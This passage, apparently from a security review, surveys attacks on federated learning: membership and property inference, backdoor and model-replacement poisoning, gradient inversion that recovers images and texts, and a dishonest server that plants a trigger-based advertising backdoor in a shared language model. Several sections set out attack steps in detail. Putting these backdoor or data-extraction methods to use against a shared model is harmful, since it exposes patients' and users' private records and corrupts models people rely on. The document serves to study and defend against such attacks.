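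Training on more records reduces the risk. In *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024) show that, for a simplified classifier and a fixed false-alarm rate, the attacker's advantage falls roughly in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of records per class. Going from 10 to 1,000 patients per diagnosis would therefore cut it about tenfold, although the formula is less accurate for numbers as small as 10. Unusual records are at higher risk to begin with, and Tobaben and colleagues estimate that protecting the most vulnerable ones would take an extremely large dataset. An unusual patient at the university hospital may therefore be more exposed than a typical one at the clinic.

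Domingo-Ferrer is sceptical that membership inference matters much in practice. Unless the training set covers a whole population, a matching record might belong to someone else with the same known characteristics, so the target can plausibly deny being in the set. Small samples make the denial more plausible. I expect this defence to weaken as the attacker learns more about the target, since few people share the same age, postcode and ten laboratory results. An attacker who knows everything except the diagnosis can also try to infer it by running one membership test for each possible diagnosis.

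### How far one record can move an average

The gap between training and test loss is closely related to the influence of single records. On average, it equals the amount by which the loss on a record rises when training uses another record in its place. A participant can limit this influence by clipping each record's gradient to a length of at most C. The average gradient over n records is

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

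so removing one record's contribution moves it by at most C/n. (Swapping the record for another moves it by at most 2C/n.) With C = 1, the limit is 0.05 for the clinic's 20 records and 0.0005 for the university hospital's 2,000. One patient can therefore have a hundred times as much influence at the clinic.

A participant can hide whether it used a particular record by adding random noise in proportion to this limit, which is the idea behind differential privacy. The clinic needs a hundred times as much noise as the university hospital for the same protection, and this may obscure what its update would have contributed. The noise affects the shared model less, because FedAvg gives the clinic a weight of only 0.9%. Noise of 0.05 at the clinic and noise of 0.0005 at the university hospital each shrink to about 0.00045 in the weighted average.

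### Learning about the group

Property inference means finding out a general feature of a training set, such as the share of patients with a condition. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) describes the original formal version, in which the attacker must tell whether the share is t₀ or a larger value, t₁. If t₀ is zero, the attacker must tell whether the property occurs at all.

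An attacker can infer what a group of patients has in common even when no single record is recoverable, because averaging removes individual differences but keeps shared patterns. Suppose that a condition raises one entry of a patient's gradient by 1 on average, and that this entry otherwise varies between patients with a standard deviation of 1. If 50% of patients have the condition instead of 20%, the average rises by 0.3, however many patients there are. Random variation in the average is about 0.22 for 20 patients, which makes the difference hard to detect, but only 0.022 for 2,000. Group characteristics are therefore easier to infer from a larger dataset, even though individual records are harder to recover.

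The last layer's gradients reveal the share of each diagnosis almost directly. With the usual classification loss, the gradient for a diagnosis's bias term is the model's average predicted probability of that diagnosis minus the diagnosis's share of the records. If an untrained model gives each of two diagnoses a probability of 50%, and the gradient for one is +0.2, then 30% of the patients have it, or 6 of the clinic's 20. *Fed-Listing* (2026) presents an attack in which an honest-but-curious server infers such shares from last-layer gradients over many rounds, after practising on simulated federations.

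The inferred property can be unrelated to the model's task. Melis and colleagues used updates to a model learning to recognise gender to infer whether people in a participant's photos wore glasses. The attacker computes updates from other photos with and without glasses, then trains a second model to tell the two kinds of update apart. Melis and colleagues point out that differential privacy for individual records does not prevent this, since the property belongs to a whole group of records.

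Domingo-Ferrer considers most property inference a minor threat to privacy because it reveals nothing about a particular person. He makes an exception for federated learning when a participant's data concerns only one or a few people. If a phone trains a model on its owner's health measurements, a property of the dataset is also a fact about the owner.

### The local update and the weighted average

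A patient's exposure depends on whose contributions an attacker can separate. The table assumes that each hospital takes one training step on all its records and the attacker knows how many records each hospital has.

| Attacker's position | What the attacker can isolate | Records in it | One record's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | The clinic's update | 20 | 5% |
| University hospital | The clinic and town hospital together | 220 | 0.45% |
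| Thief at the clinic | The town and university hospitals together | 2,200 | 0.045% |
| Outsider with two successive shared models | All three hospitals together | 2,220 | 0.045% |

A thief at the clinic can learn much less about the other hospitals' patients than the server can learn about the clinic's. Of all the participants, the university hospital can learn the most about the others' patients, because so few records remain once it subtracts its own contribution. Breaking into the smallest participant therefore reveals the least about patients elsewhere.

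But dilution protects records by mixing them, and merely shrinking a record's contribution doesn't hide it. Suppose the patient with record (2, 5) is the only one in all three hospitals to activate a certain neuron. Averaging multiplies that neuron's weight and bias gradients by the same small factor, which cancels when the weight gradients are divided by the bias gradient, so the result is still (2, 5). A rare word poses a similar problem, since just one user may be responsible for the change in its embedding row.

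### Local steps, large batches and missing labels

Most of these calculations assume a single training step. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning*, recover the gradient from a weight update by dividing by the learning rate. But after the clinic's ten steps, the update combines ten gradients, and all but the first are computed at intermediate weights that the server never receives.

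Extra local training steps don't always hide the participant's data. If the participant trained repeatedly on one record using plain gradient descent, each step would change a first-layer neuron's weights by some multiple of the record and its bias by the same multiplier, so the total changes would still reveal the record exactly. With several records, each step's weight change mixes them in different proportions, and the inputs to deeper layers also change.

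Local steps also complicate the C/n limit. If the clinic and the university hospital both make five passes over their records in batches of ten, each record contributes at most C/10 to the average gradient in each of five steps. The university hospital's patients are better hidden because its update combines 1,000 steps, while the clinic's combines only 10. Clipping limits only these direct contributions, but a record used early also changes the weights and so affects every later gradient.

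The theory gives no general batch size above which recovery becomes impossible. The count of 254 images treats every pixel as a separate unknown, but real images are far more regular, and sentences follow grammar. An attacker can use this regularity to rule out most candidate records. Gong and colleagues use it to reconstruct images from fewer measurements than pixels.

Labels are also harder to recover from several records than from one. Geiping and colleagues assume that the attacker knows them, which is reasonable for a single record. If a model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second is correct, the bias gradients in the last layer are 0.5, −0.7 and 0.2. The only negative gradient marks the correct diagnosis. Adding a second patient, who has the first diagnosis and gradients of −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, changes the sums to 0.1, −0.4 and 0.3, so the first diagnosis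 no longer has a negative gradient. The server could still work out both labels if it knew the model's average predictions for these two patients, but it has to estimate them. Kalikman and colleagues' attack doesn't need labels, but it assumes that the attacker knows how many texts are in the batch and how long each one is.

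## Experiments with corrupted participants

In theory, one corrupted participant can set a plain average to any value for one round. If the attacker wrecks the model, the operator will probably notice and go back to an earlier version. A model that works normally and malfunctions only on inputs the attacker chooses is more useful to the attacker and harder to detect. In 2018, a group at Cornell Tech showed that a single participant could produce such a model.

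### One participant in one round

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, simulated two federations. In the first, 100 participants trained a network to classify small colour photos from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes, and the server picked ten participants per round. The attacker wanted the network to label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a striped wall. In the second federation, 83,293 Reddit users with an average of 247 posts each trained a model to predict the next word, as a phone keyboard does, and the server picked 100 users per round. The attacker wanted the model to finish a chosen phrase with a chosen word, such as "search online using" with "Bing". Nobody has to tamper with the input later to trigger such a backdoor, because anyone who types the phrase gets the attacker's word.

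The attacker first trains a copy of the shared model on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples until it handles both. In these simulations, averaging would shrink the resulting change about a hundredfold, so the attacker enlarges the update a hundredfold before sending it. This simplifies the method in Blanchard and colleagues' lemma by ignoring everyone else's updates. Late in training, honest updates mostly cancel out, so the new shared model is close to the attacker's copy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this attack "model replacement".

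After the attacker's one round, the shared model gave the attacker's answer on almost 100% of backdoor inputs, and its accuracy on the main task did not change. An attacker who trained on the same examples but sent an update of normal size failed to plant the backdoor. Honest training gradually erased successful backdoors, but even a fairly weak one, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", worked for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors lasted longer if the phrase was unusual or if the attacker acted late in training. A single update could plant ten word backdoors, each with at least 90% success, while main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%.

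The design favoured the attacker in some ways. Bagdasaryan and colleagues put the attacker into the round, whereas a particular Reddit user would wait 833 rounds on average for the server to pick them. Only the attacker had photos with the backdoor feature, and they note that a backdoor disappears from the model faster if honest participants have similar photos. They also measured success on the image task with altered versions of three photos, so the 100% figure is little evidence of how well the backdoor would work on other green cars.

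An attacker can shorten the wait by corrupting more participants. With 0.01% of the Reddit users corrupted, or about eight people, the word backdoors reached an average success of 50% over 100 rounds. To get a similar effect by poisoning data alone, an attacker would need 2.5% of users (about 2,000 people) according to the paper's results section, or 400 people according to its introduction. Either figure is at least fifty times the number needed when the attacker also controls the update.

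Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tried several defences. The median resists enlarged updates, but it reduced the word model's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attacker. Krum made the attack easier because it adopts one participant's update whole, so the attacker only has to stay close to the current model and doesn't need to enlarge the update. Clipping with added noise helped more. The attacker needed about 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round, and even then only some of the phrases worked. Settings strict enough to stop the attack completely also greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

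### The 2021 reply

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of them at Google, replied that research on poisoning had exaggerated the danger to real systems. They argued that an attacker could realistically poison the data on up to 0.1% of phones but alter the updates from only 0.01%, because altering updates requires breaking into each phone's software. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock them, or rent access to hacked ones, but would also need engineers to keep up with changes to the app. People with that much access to phones could make money more directly, for example by stealing bank logins.

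Their main simulation used FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits from 3,400 writers, which they split further into 34,000 participants. The server picked 50 per round for 500 rounds. They also used CIFAR-10 and a set of shopping records called Purchase. The paper's introduction gives these accuracies for plain averaging:

| Task | No attack | 0.1% poison their data | 0.01% alter their updates |
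|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Three or four corrupted phones out of 34,000 reduced accuracy on FEMNIST from 83.4% to 73.4%, which means 60% more errors. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude from results like these that even plain averaging is "highly robust". But the attack succeeded by the standard they use elsewhere in the paper, where they call a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a commercial service because a competitor could benefit from it.

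The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the loss. A later section puts it at about 2 points for altered updates and 5 points for poisoned data, reversing the earlier ranking of the two attacks. The CIFAR-10 figure for altered updates is hard to interpret because 0.01% of that federation's 1,000 participants is a tenth of a participant.

More importantly, the researchers recorded the best accuracy that the model reached in any round. They also report that, under plain averaging, an attacker who alters updates stops all further learning as soon as the server picks one corrupted participant. In the FEMNIST federation, the server picks one in about 0.5% of rounds, or two or three times in 500 rounds. The 73.4% is therefore probably the accuracy that the model reached before the first attack. An operator who saved and tested every version could still use the best one, but could not improve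 it while the attacker remained.

A real phone federation may select up to 5,000 phones per round. If 0.01% of phones are corrupted, at least one takes part in 39% of rounds of that size, and plain averaging would rarely get more than a few undisturbed rounds in a row. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that larger rounds strengthen this attack, but their simulations used rounds of 25 to 50 participants.

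Their results for clipped averaging support their conclusion much better. With clipping, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one point on any of the three tasks at the shares of corrupted participants they consider realistic. When they let 0.1% of participants alter their updates for 5,000 rounds, accuracy with clipping fell by less than five points. Limiting how many records each participant could contribute was usually enough to protect against poisoned data.

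These experiments all concern untargeted attacks, which reduce accuracy on inputs in general. Shejwalkar and colleagues chose them because they affect every user and because an operator who doesn't know what accuracy was achievable may not notice a loss of a few points. They also considered untargeted attacks harder to carry out, and said that nobody had studied them under realistic conditions. Backdoors are at least as hard to notice, because they can leave accuracy unchanged. In an appendix, they mention that simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, although it fails as an untargeted attack even on an undefended system. A federation that is "highly robust" to untargeted attacks can therefore still be vulnerable to backdoors.

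The conclusion also doesn't transfer easily to hospitals. The researchers dismissed altered updates from organisations as impractical, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. They tested only poisoned data from the organisations' patients or customers, in a federation of 50, and found no effect. The thief who steals the clinic's computer and credentials has already got past those safeguards. In a federation of three, there are also far fewer honest participants to outweigh the clinic's update.

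### Attackers who have to wait for selection

Random selection also plays a large part in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, a measurement study from March 2026. It simulates 100 participants, of whom between one and ten are corrupted, and the server picks ten per round. The researchers ran up to six published backdoor attacks on each of six datasets, two each of images, text and tables. One of the tabular datasets contains hospital discharge records from Texas. The server used plain averaging with no defence.

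The researchers compared an idealised setting, where participants had similar data and equally good devices and connections, with a practical one, where their data differed, slower devices trained less, and some uploads failed. Corrupted participants had to wait for random selection and could not enlarge their updates. Most studies report a backdoor's success in the final round, but this one averaged it over the last tenth of training and also measured how much it fluctuated.

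Under idealised conditions, several attacks worked almost every time on many of the datasets. Under practical conditions, the results depended heavily on the data. On the hospital records, an attack that plants its backdoor on inputs honest participants rarely have remained effective, but three others did much worse. On CIFAR-10 and both text datasets, several attacks still did well. Corrupting more participants did not always help the attacker, and success often varied a lot between rounds. On the shopping records, an attack that divides its trigger among several participants did well at one share of corrupted participants, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share, which an operator would probably notice.

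The researchers conclude that earlier tests substantially overestimated the risk, but that backdoors remain a real threat. Their evidence supports the point that a single headline success rate can mislead. It is weaker evidence against model replacement, which did badly in both tables, because the practical setting forbids the enlarged update that makes the attack work. The researchers defend this ban on the grounds that enlarged updates damage ordinary accuracy, and that many platforms let the server see individual updates and so detect large ones. But the server will detect them only if someone has programmed it to check. The study also omits its results for untargeted attacks, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the figures from 2021.

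Its argument from random selection needs care. The researchers calculate that a participant with a 10% chance of selection takes part in five given rounds with a probability of only

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

which is one in 100,000. That is correct, but an attacker rarely needs five particular rounds. The probability that the server picks the same participant at least once in 50 rounds is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

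and the probability that it picks them at least five times is 57%. Training on images lasts 2,000 rounds in this study, so each corrupted participant can expect about 200 turns. If ten of the 100 participants are corrupted, the chance that at least one is present in each of five given rounds is 13%.

The researchers also calculate that an attacker must corrupt at least 71 of the 100 participants to be 99% certain of having at least four corrupted participants in a round. This is a serious obstacle for attacks that need several colluding participants at once. Random selection also hinders an attacker whose backdoor disappears within a few rounds and must be constantly renewed. It offers little protection against an attack that needs a corrupted participant to be selected only once, at any time late in training.

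If an attacker controls many phones, the chance that the server picks at least one of them depends on the share of participants that are corrupted and the number the server picks, and hardly at all on the size of the federation. The last column below is calculated from the two before it. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Federation | Participants | Picked per round | Corrupted | Rounds with an attacker |
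|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, words | 83,293 | 100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* | 100 | 10 | 1% to 10% | 10% to 67% |
| Large phone federation | 10 million | 5,000 | 0.01% | 39% |
| Four hospitals | 4 | 4 | 1 hospital | 100% |

Waiting for selection is therefore a real obstacle for an attacker in a phone federation with small rounds. It is a much smaller obstacle when rounds are large, and it is no obstacle when the corrupted participant is a hospital that joins every round.

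### How researchers test defences

A defence can seem effective because the test was easy. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, surveyed 50 papers that proposed or studied defences. About 30% relied solely on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. About half used participants with similar data, and about 40% used simple attacks such as random noise. Only 24% simulated a setting similar to a federation of phones, and only 4% checked how well the model worked for individual participants.

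To find out how much these choices matter, they retested three defences. With 20% of participants corrupted, the trimmed mean lost less than one point of accuracy on MNIST under FedAvg, but up to 50 on CIFAR-10. A program for detecting malicious participants caught all of them on MNIST and none on FEMNIST, where the data comes from writers with different handwriting. On pictures of clothing, the trimmed mean's accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 59% as they made participants' data more uneven, and a stronger attack reduced it to 51%. This agrees with the theory that differences between honest participants limit every robust rule.

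Khan and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2021 reply, found one result that favours plain averaging. They simulated a federation of 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a website for programming questions, with 50 users per round. An established untargeted attack had no effect when it controlled less than 2% of all users. Rare selection can't explain this, since an attacker who controls 2% of users has at least one of them in 64% of rounds. The server passed each average through Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the size of every step, which may have weakened the attack. The failure of one attack is also only weak evidence that plain averaging can withstand an attacker who sends an arbitrarily large update.

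In a much broader comparison, *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used two training methods and distributed the data either similarly or unevenly across participants, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Every participant joined every round, as hospitals do.

Their results complicate Khan and colleagues' advice to avoid simple attacks, because a good test needs both simple and sophisticated ones. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy averaged 71.2% without an attack. Random noise reduced this to 50.3%, averaged over the defences, and reversing the direction of updates reduced it to 54.2%. A more sophisticated attack, which keeps its updates within the normal spread of honest ones, reduced it only to 65.7%. Staying within that spread limits how much damage an attacker can do, so crude attacks do more harm when a defence fails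 to filter them out.

MNIST is not always easy either. On average, most of the untargeted attacks in the benchmark reduced MNIST accuracy from 95% to between 56% and 67%. Whether a dataset makes a defence look good evidently depends on the attack and on how the researchers divide the data.

For backdoors, the benchmark almost reverses the result from 2018. Adding mislabelled examples with a visible trigger succeeded on 73% of test inputs for MNIST and 74% for CIFAR-10, averaged over the defences, while model replacement succeeded on 58% and 57%. This is probably because attackers in the benchmark take part in every round, so they can keep renewing a backdoor that would fade after a single attempt. An attacker with only one turn benefits most from enlarging its update, but a corrupted hospital may do better by sending ordinary-looking updates every round.

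Model replacement also reduced average accuracy on the main MNIST task from about 95% without an attack to 70%. This supports the 2026 study's objection that enlarged updates can reveal an attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw no such loss, but in that experiment they used no defence and enlarged an update only once, late enough in training for honest updates to cancel each other out.

Clipping was very effective against untargeted attacks in the 2021 simulations, but it barely affected backdoors on MNIST, which succeeded on 75.6% of test inputs with clipping and 76.7% with plain averaging. Krum reduced their success rate to 29.1%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum helps the attacker, but they had designed their update to be the one that Krum would choose. Krum filters out attacks much more easily when they are not designed to exploit it.

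Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust when participants' data differ. For unevenly divided digits under untargeted attacks, they report these average accuracies, with a range where the two training methods gave different results:

| Rule | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 47% to 57% |
| Trimmed mean | 40% to 49% |
| Median | 52% to 60% |
| FLTrust | 88% to 91% |

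Unlike the other three, FLTrust has the server train on a small, clean dataset of its own and give less weight to updates that point in a different direction from its own. This method does not need an honest majority, but someone has to collect data that resembles the participants' data, which may be difficult in a federation that exists because nobody can pool that data. If the clean dataset contains few patients like the clinic's, the server may also give too little weight to the clinic's honest updates.

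### What the simulations leave open

In every simulation, the researchers decide how many participants to corrupt. Shejwalkar and colleagues call 0.01% practical for attacks that alter updates, while the 2026 study calls 1% to 10% practical, at least a hundred times as many. Determining which is closer to reality requires evidence about infected phones and hacked hospitals, which more simulations cannot provide.

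Experiments usually pick the attackers at random from a simulated population, which leaves out the possibility that a shared software flaw could expose many real participants together. If every corrupted phone runs the same software version and charges overnight in the same country, many of them may become available to the server at the same time. Corrupted phones could then average 0.01% of participants across all rounds but make up a much larger share in a few of them.

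The participants are often artificial as well. Researchers typically divide CIFAR-10 among simulated participants using a random formula that gives some more cars and others more birds. Reddit users and FEMNIST's writers are more realistic because they are real people with their own habits. Hospitals differ in their scanners, patients and ways of recording a diagnosis, and a random division of photos captures very little of those differences.

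These experiments also don't include an operator who investigates suspicious results. A company that compares each new model with the last and tests it on a small group of users before release might stop many untargeted attacks. The same checks could easily miss a backdoor, since testers are unlikely to type the attacker's trigger phrase by chance. The harm could depend more on how often operators run such checks and how quickly they act on the results than on the choice of aggregation rule.

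Finally, a successful attack proves that someone can corrupt the model under the tested conditions, but a failed one may only mean that the researchers did not find the right method. Khan and colleagues demonstrated this by writing an attack specifically for the program for detecting malicious participants. In this attack, corrupted participants send updates close to what the program expects. At least some attackers escaped detection in all but one test, including on MNIST, where the program had previously caught every attacker.

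## Experiments that recover training data from updates

An attacker who can't copy records from a participant's device has to reconstruct them from what is shared during training. The server can use each participant's update, and other participants can use the combined model. Researchers have tested attacks from both positions, and the results depend on which position the attacker holds, how many records were used to compute the update, and whether those records are images or text.

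### Images from one participant's update

The early experiments assumed an attacker at the server who had one participant's gradient. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces them to DLG, the 2019 attack that introduced the search for an image whose gradient matches the participant's. Geiping and colleagues' 2020 version also favours images in which neighbouring pixels have similar values, as they usually do in real photos.

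*Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) pointed out that the 2020 attack implicitly relied on two strong assumptions: that the server knows the labels and that it knows the statistics used for batch normalisation. Batch normalisation layers, which many image networks have, rescale their inputs by the average and spread of the current batch. The paper also noted that such attacks had worked only on batches of up to 100 images. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) showed that these statistics shift during training, which causes errors to build up in the earlier attacks, but it also presented an attack that could succeed while participants were updating their statistics.

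By 2025 there were three main ways to rebuild images from updates, and Guo and colleagues tested all of them. An honest-but-curious server can search for images with a matching gradient, as DLG does, or use a generator, a network that produces realistic images. A malicious server can alter the model so that the update reveals the images much more directly.

Guo and colleagues consider the plain search the most practical attack because it requires only the update. But its results were poor, and larger batches, larger images and several local training steps each made them worse. Searching among the outputs of a ready-made generator gave much better-looking images, but these resembled the originals only in content. Other generator-based methods could recover the originals, but they needed either the sigmoid activation function or a separate set of training images.

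A well-trained model was harder to attack than an untrained one because its gradients for different images are more alike. This supports EDPS and AEPD's warning that updates from early rounds reveal the most. Images with the same label also have similar gradients, so a batch with many repeated labels is harder to invert. A clinic whose 20 patients all have different diagnoses is therefore easier to attack than one whose patients share a diagnosis.

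Guo and colleagues also prove that the reconstruction error has an upper limit that grows with the square root of the product of the batch size and the number of values per image. They use this limit to explain why large batches protect participants, but it is weak support, and the case for large batches rests on the experiments. The total error over a batch grows at the same rate even when the average error per pixel stays constant, and an upper limit on the error can't show that an attack must fail. The proof also assumes that the attacker's search has a single minimum, which is rarely true of neural networks.

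In *The Federation Strikes Back*, a survey of privacy attacks and defences, Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) call local training with FedAvg surprisingly helpful as a defence because it hides the intermediate weights from the server. Guo and colleagues likewise found that taking several local steps is itself a defence against the plain search. When participants trained only a small set of added weights, as companies often do with large pre-trained models, attackers rebuilt small images fairly well but failed on ImageNet's larger photos.

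Guo and colleagues conclude that participants can stop worrying about current inversion attacks if they avoid the sigmoid, use large batches and several local steps, and check each model they receive. This advice may be reasonable for images but is not safe for text.

### Text from one participant's update

Text used to be harder to recover than images because an attacker can't gradually adjust one word into another. The test used in *DAGER* made recovering text much easier. In June 2026, Kalikman and colleagues published *TIGER*, a successor to *DAGER* that tolerates more noise.

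The TIGER attack was tested on Gemma 3, a Google language model with 4 billion weights, using the gradient from one participant's batch of Wikipedia passages. TIGER recovers each passage from left to right. For each position, it starts with a random vector, moves it as close as possible to the span of the gradient in each of the first 15 layers, and picks the token whose vector is nearest. It repeats this from 500 random starting points, taking 3,000 steps from each.

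The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure the overlap between the recovered and real tokens from 0 to 100, ignoring their order. Each passage was 16 tokens long, and the column headings give the standard deviation of the random noise added to every entry of the gradient.

| Passages in the batch | No noise | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
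| 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

DAGER did nearly as well without noise, scoring between 86 and 94, but scored zero with any noise. So noise that defeats one attack may barely affect another, especially if the participant trains on a single text.

The lowest scores in the table probably reflect little recovered text. An older attack called LAMP scored between 10 and 23 on another Google model while recovering very little, and a guess made up of common words would also partly overlap with the real text. The noise was also fairly mild. When Kalikman and colleagues trained Gemma 3 on a set of invented facts, its accuracy on a multiple-choice test hardly fell until the noise exceeded 0.01, ten times the highest level in the table. An operator might therefore be able to add enough noise to stop TIGER with little harm to the model.

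TIGER was more fragile on EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model in which every token's vector depends on the whole text, so the attacker has to recover all the tokens at once. TIGER's score fell from 90.8 for one text to 60.3 for sixteen. Noise of 0.00001 reduced these scores to 48.1 and 22.3, and the score for sixteen texts was then no better than LAMP's.

### A server that breaks the rules

A malicious server can alter the model's weights to keep records separate in the update, or change the architecture by adding a layer for that purpose. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, altering the architecture gave high-quality copies of the original images regardless of batch size, image size or number of local steps. Altering only the weights gave somewhat worse copies, but large batches and local steps did not prevent this attack either.

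Guo and colleagues nevertheless call these attacks impractical because participants can easily detect the changes, but that only works if someone checks the model. A hospital can compare the model it receives with the architecture the partners agreed on. Phone owners can't realistically do this, and the program that would have to check the model usually comes from the company that runs the server. Altered weights should also be harder to spot than an extra layer, since the weights change in every round.

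A server can also do harm without sending participants anything unusual. Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Aggregator Cheats*, describe a server that uses leaked words to plant advertising in a shared model that answers questions. Their attack works as follows:

1. In every fifth round, the server tests which tokens fit each participant's update and keeps the best matches.
2. It gives these words to another language model, GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3, which writes plausible questions and answers around them.
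3. The same model writes altered versions, in which the question contains a trigger such as "Can you suggest a clinic?" and the answer recommends a particular clinic.
4. After the last round, the server trains the shared model on both sets and then releases it.

In the main experiments, four participants trained language models with 7 or 8 billion weights on medical, mental-health or legal questions. Each participant took four local training steps per round, using batches of five examples. With Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, the trigger produced the advertisement 90 to 100% of the time in the medical tests.

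The server could have planted a backdoor without reading any updates, since it controls the shared model. The updates help it to avoid notice. Zhu and colleagues compared several sources of text for the final training step on one medical dataset, with DeepSeek-V3 marking the answers to ordinary questions out of ten:

| Text used to plant the backdoor | Advertisement appears | Quality of ordinary answers |
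|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.69 |
| Written by a language model that knows only the topic | 93% | 4.67 |
| Public medical questions | 32% | 5.75 |
| Participants' own data | 95% | 7.47 |
| Written by GPT-4.1 from leaked words | 95% | 7.41 |

People would probably complain about a model whose average mark dropped from 7.69 to 4.67, but probably not if it dropped only to 7.41. The marks are a rough guide, though, because on another medical dataset the attack based on GPT-4.1 raised the average from 6.99 to 7.38, which suggests that they partly reflect how well GPT-4.1 writes.

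The attack uses leaked words to learn what the participants' data is like in general, without ever recovering a complete record. This makes it similar to property inference, such as Melis and colleagues' discovery of glasses in participants' photos. Such knowledge can do harm even when it identifies nobody, and here it lets a dishonest server corrupt the model without being noticed.

### One participant reading the others' texts

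In all of these experiments the attacker is the server, so they show little about the danger from a weak participant. In November 2026, Shrikanth and colleagues studied an attacker in the same position as the thief at the clinic, an ordinary participant who follows the protocol and sees only the shared model.

The attacker has the shared model from before and after a round. Dividing the difference by the learning rate gives the average gradient, G. If c participants took part with equal weight and the attacker's own gradient was A, the average gradient of the others is

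R = (cG − A) / (c − 1)

The attacker then searches R for sentences:

1. List the others' tokens, using the rows that changed in the table for reading tokens.
2. Build candidate sentences from those tokens, one token at a time. The gradient for each token in the prediction table contains traces of the texts that came before it. The attacker checks how well each partial sentence matches these traces, also considers how fluent it is, and continues with the best few.
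3. Check each candidate. The attacker computes the gradient that the sentence would have produced and looks for it in R. At least three different tokens must match at about the same scale, and one of them must be near the end, so that the attacker doesn't accept half a sentence.
4. Subtract the gradients of all confirmed sentences from R and start again. The attack ends when a pass finds nothing new.

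Shrikanth and colleagues tested the attack on two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, and on GPT-J. The texts came from film reviews, emails from the energy company Enron, and medical papers. There were 4 to 32 other participants, each with 8 to 128 texts, usually cut to 8 or 16 tokens. This gave 256 to 65,536 tokens per round.

In the reference setting, four participants each trained the smaller Pythia on 32 film reviews of 16 tokens. The attacker identified 866 of the 921 different tokens, with no false positives. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 texts exactly, and seven more passes added 49, for a total of 100 (78.1%). None of the accepted texts was wrong. The attack recovered nothing without the comparison in the second step, and 48 texts without the fluency score.

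None of the three earlier attacks that Shrikanth and colleagues tried, including DAGER, recovered a single text exactly. Counting only exact matches understates how much DAGER recovers, because it can't identify the last token of a text and so fails even when every other token is right. But the new attack also did better in nearly all settings on measures that give credit for partial recovery.

The attacker recovered names, phone numbers, a home address and a mention of a doctor's appointment from the Enron emails. The attack also needs little computing power. On a single graphics processor, it took about a minute or less for 32 short texts and between 11 and 19 minutes for 64 longer ones.

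In the headline result, the attack recovered up to 80.2% of texts from updates with up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension. DAGER stops working once the number of tokens reaches that dimension. Only one of the listed set-ups, GPT-J with 16 participants and 64 texts each, has exactly four times as many tokens. The 80.2% probably comes from that set-up, in which case the attack recovered 821 of 1,024 texts.

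Recovery still falls as the round grows. These are the results for the smaller Pythia:

| Texts in the round | Tokens in each | Tokens ÷ hidden dimension | Film reviews | Emails | Medical papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16 | 2.7 | 78% | 96% | 91% |
| 512 | 8 | 5.3 | 41% to 43% | – | – |
| 512 | 16 | 10.7 | 8% | 9% | 15% |

The middle row has a range because Shrikanth and colleagues reached 512 texts in two ways, by adding participants and by giving each participant more texts. The choice of method made almost no difference. Privacy therefore depends on the total number of texts in the round, and having many participants gives no protection if each contributes only one or two texts.

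The attack also works less well on longer texts. With 32 emails, the attacker recovered everything up to a limit of 48 tokens per email, but much less at 96. Some of the texts the attacker accepted were also wrong, a fifth of them at 64 tokens and a third at 96, where precision fell to 66.7%. The 100% precision claimed in the paper's abstract holds only for the shorter texts.

This matters for hospitals because medical notes are long. *De-identification is not enough*, a study of privacy attacks on clinical notes, used up to 4,000 tokens from each note. Twenty notes of that length contain 80,000 tokens, more than the largest round that Shrikanth and colleagues tested. If the three hospitals in the earlier example trained on 16-token summaries instead, the university hospital would be looking for 220 texts, a number between those in the first and last rows of the table. The thief at the clinic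 would be looking for 2,200, far more than the attack could handle with this model. A larger model or a federation that combined gradients after every small batch would help the thief.

The full attack also requires a model in which two parts of each layer process the same input in parallel. Pythia and GPT-J are built this way, but many other language models aren't. On GPT-2, a reduced version of the attack was tested on 672 texts in the three smaller settings. It accepted 57 texts, of which 38 were right. It recovered nothing in the largest setting. On the newer Mistral-7B, it recovered 7 of 32 short texts.

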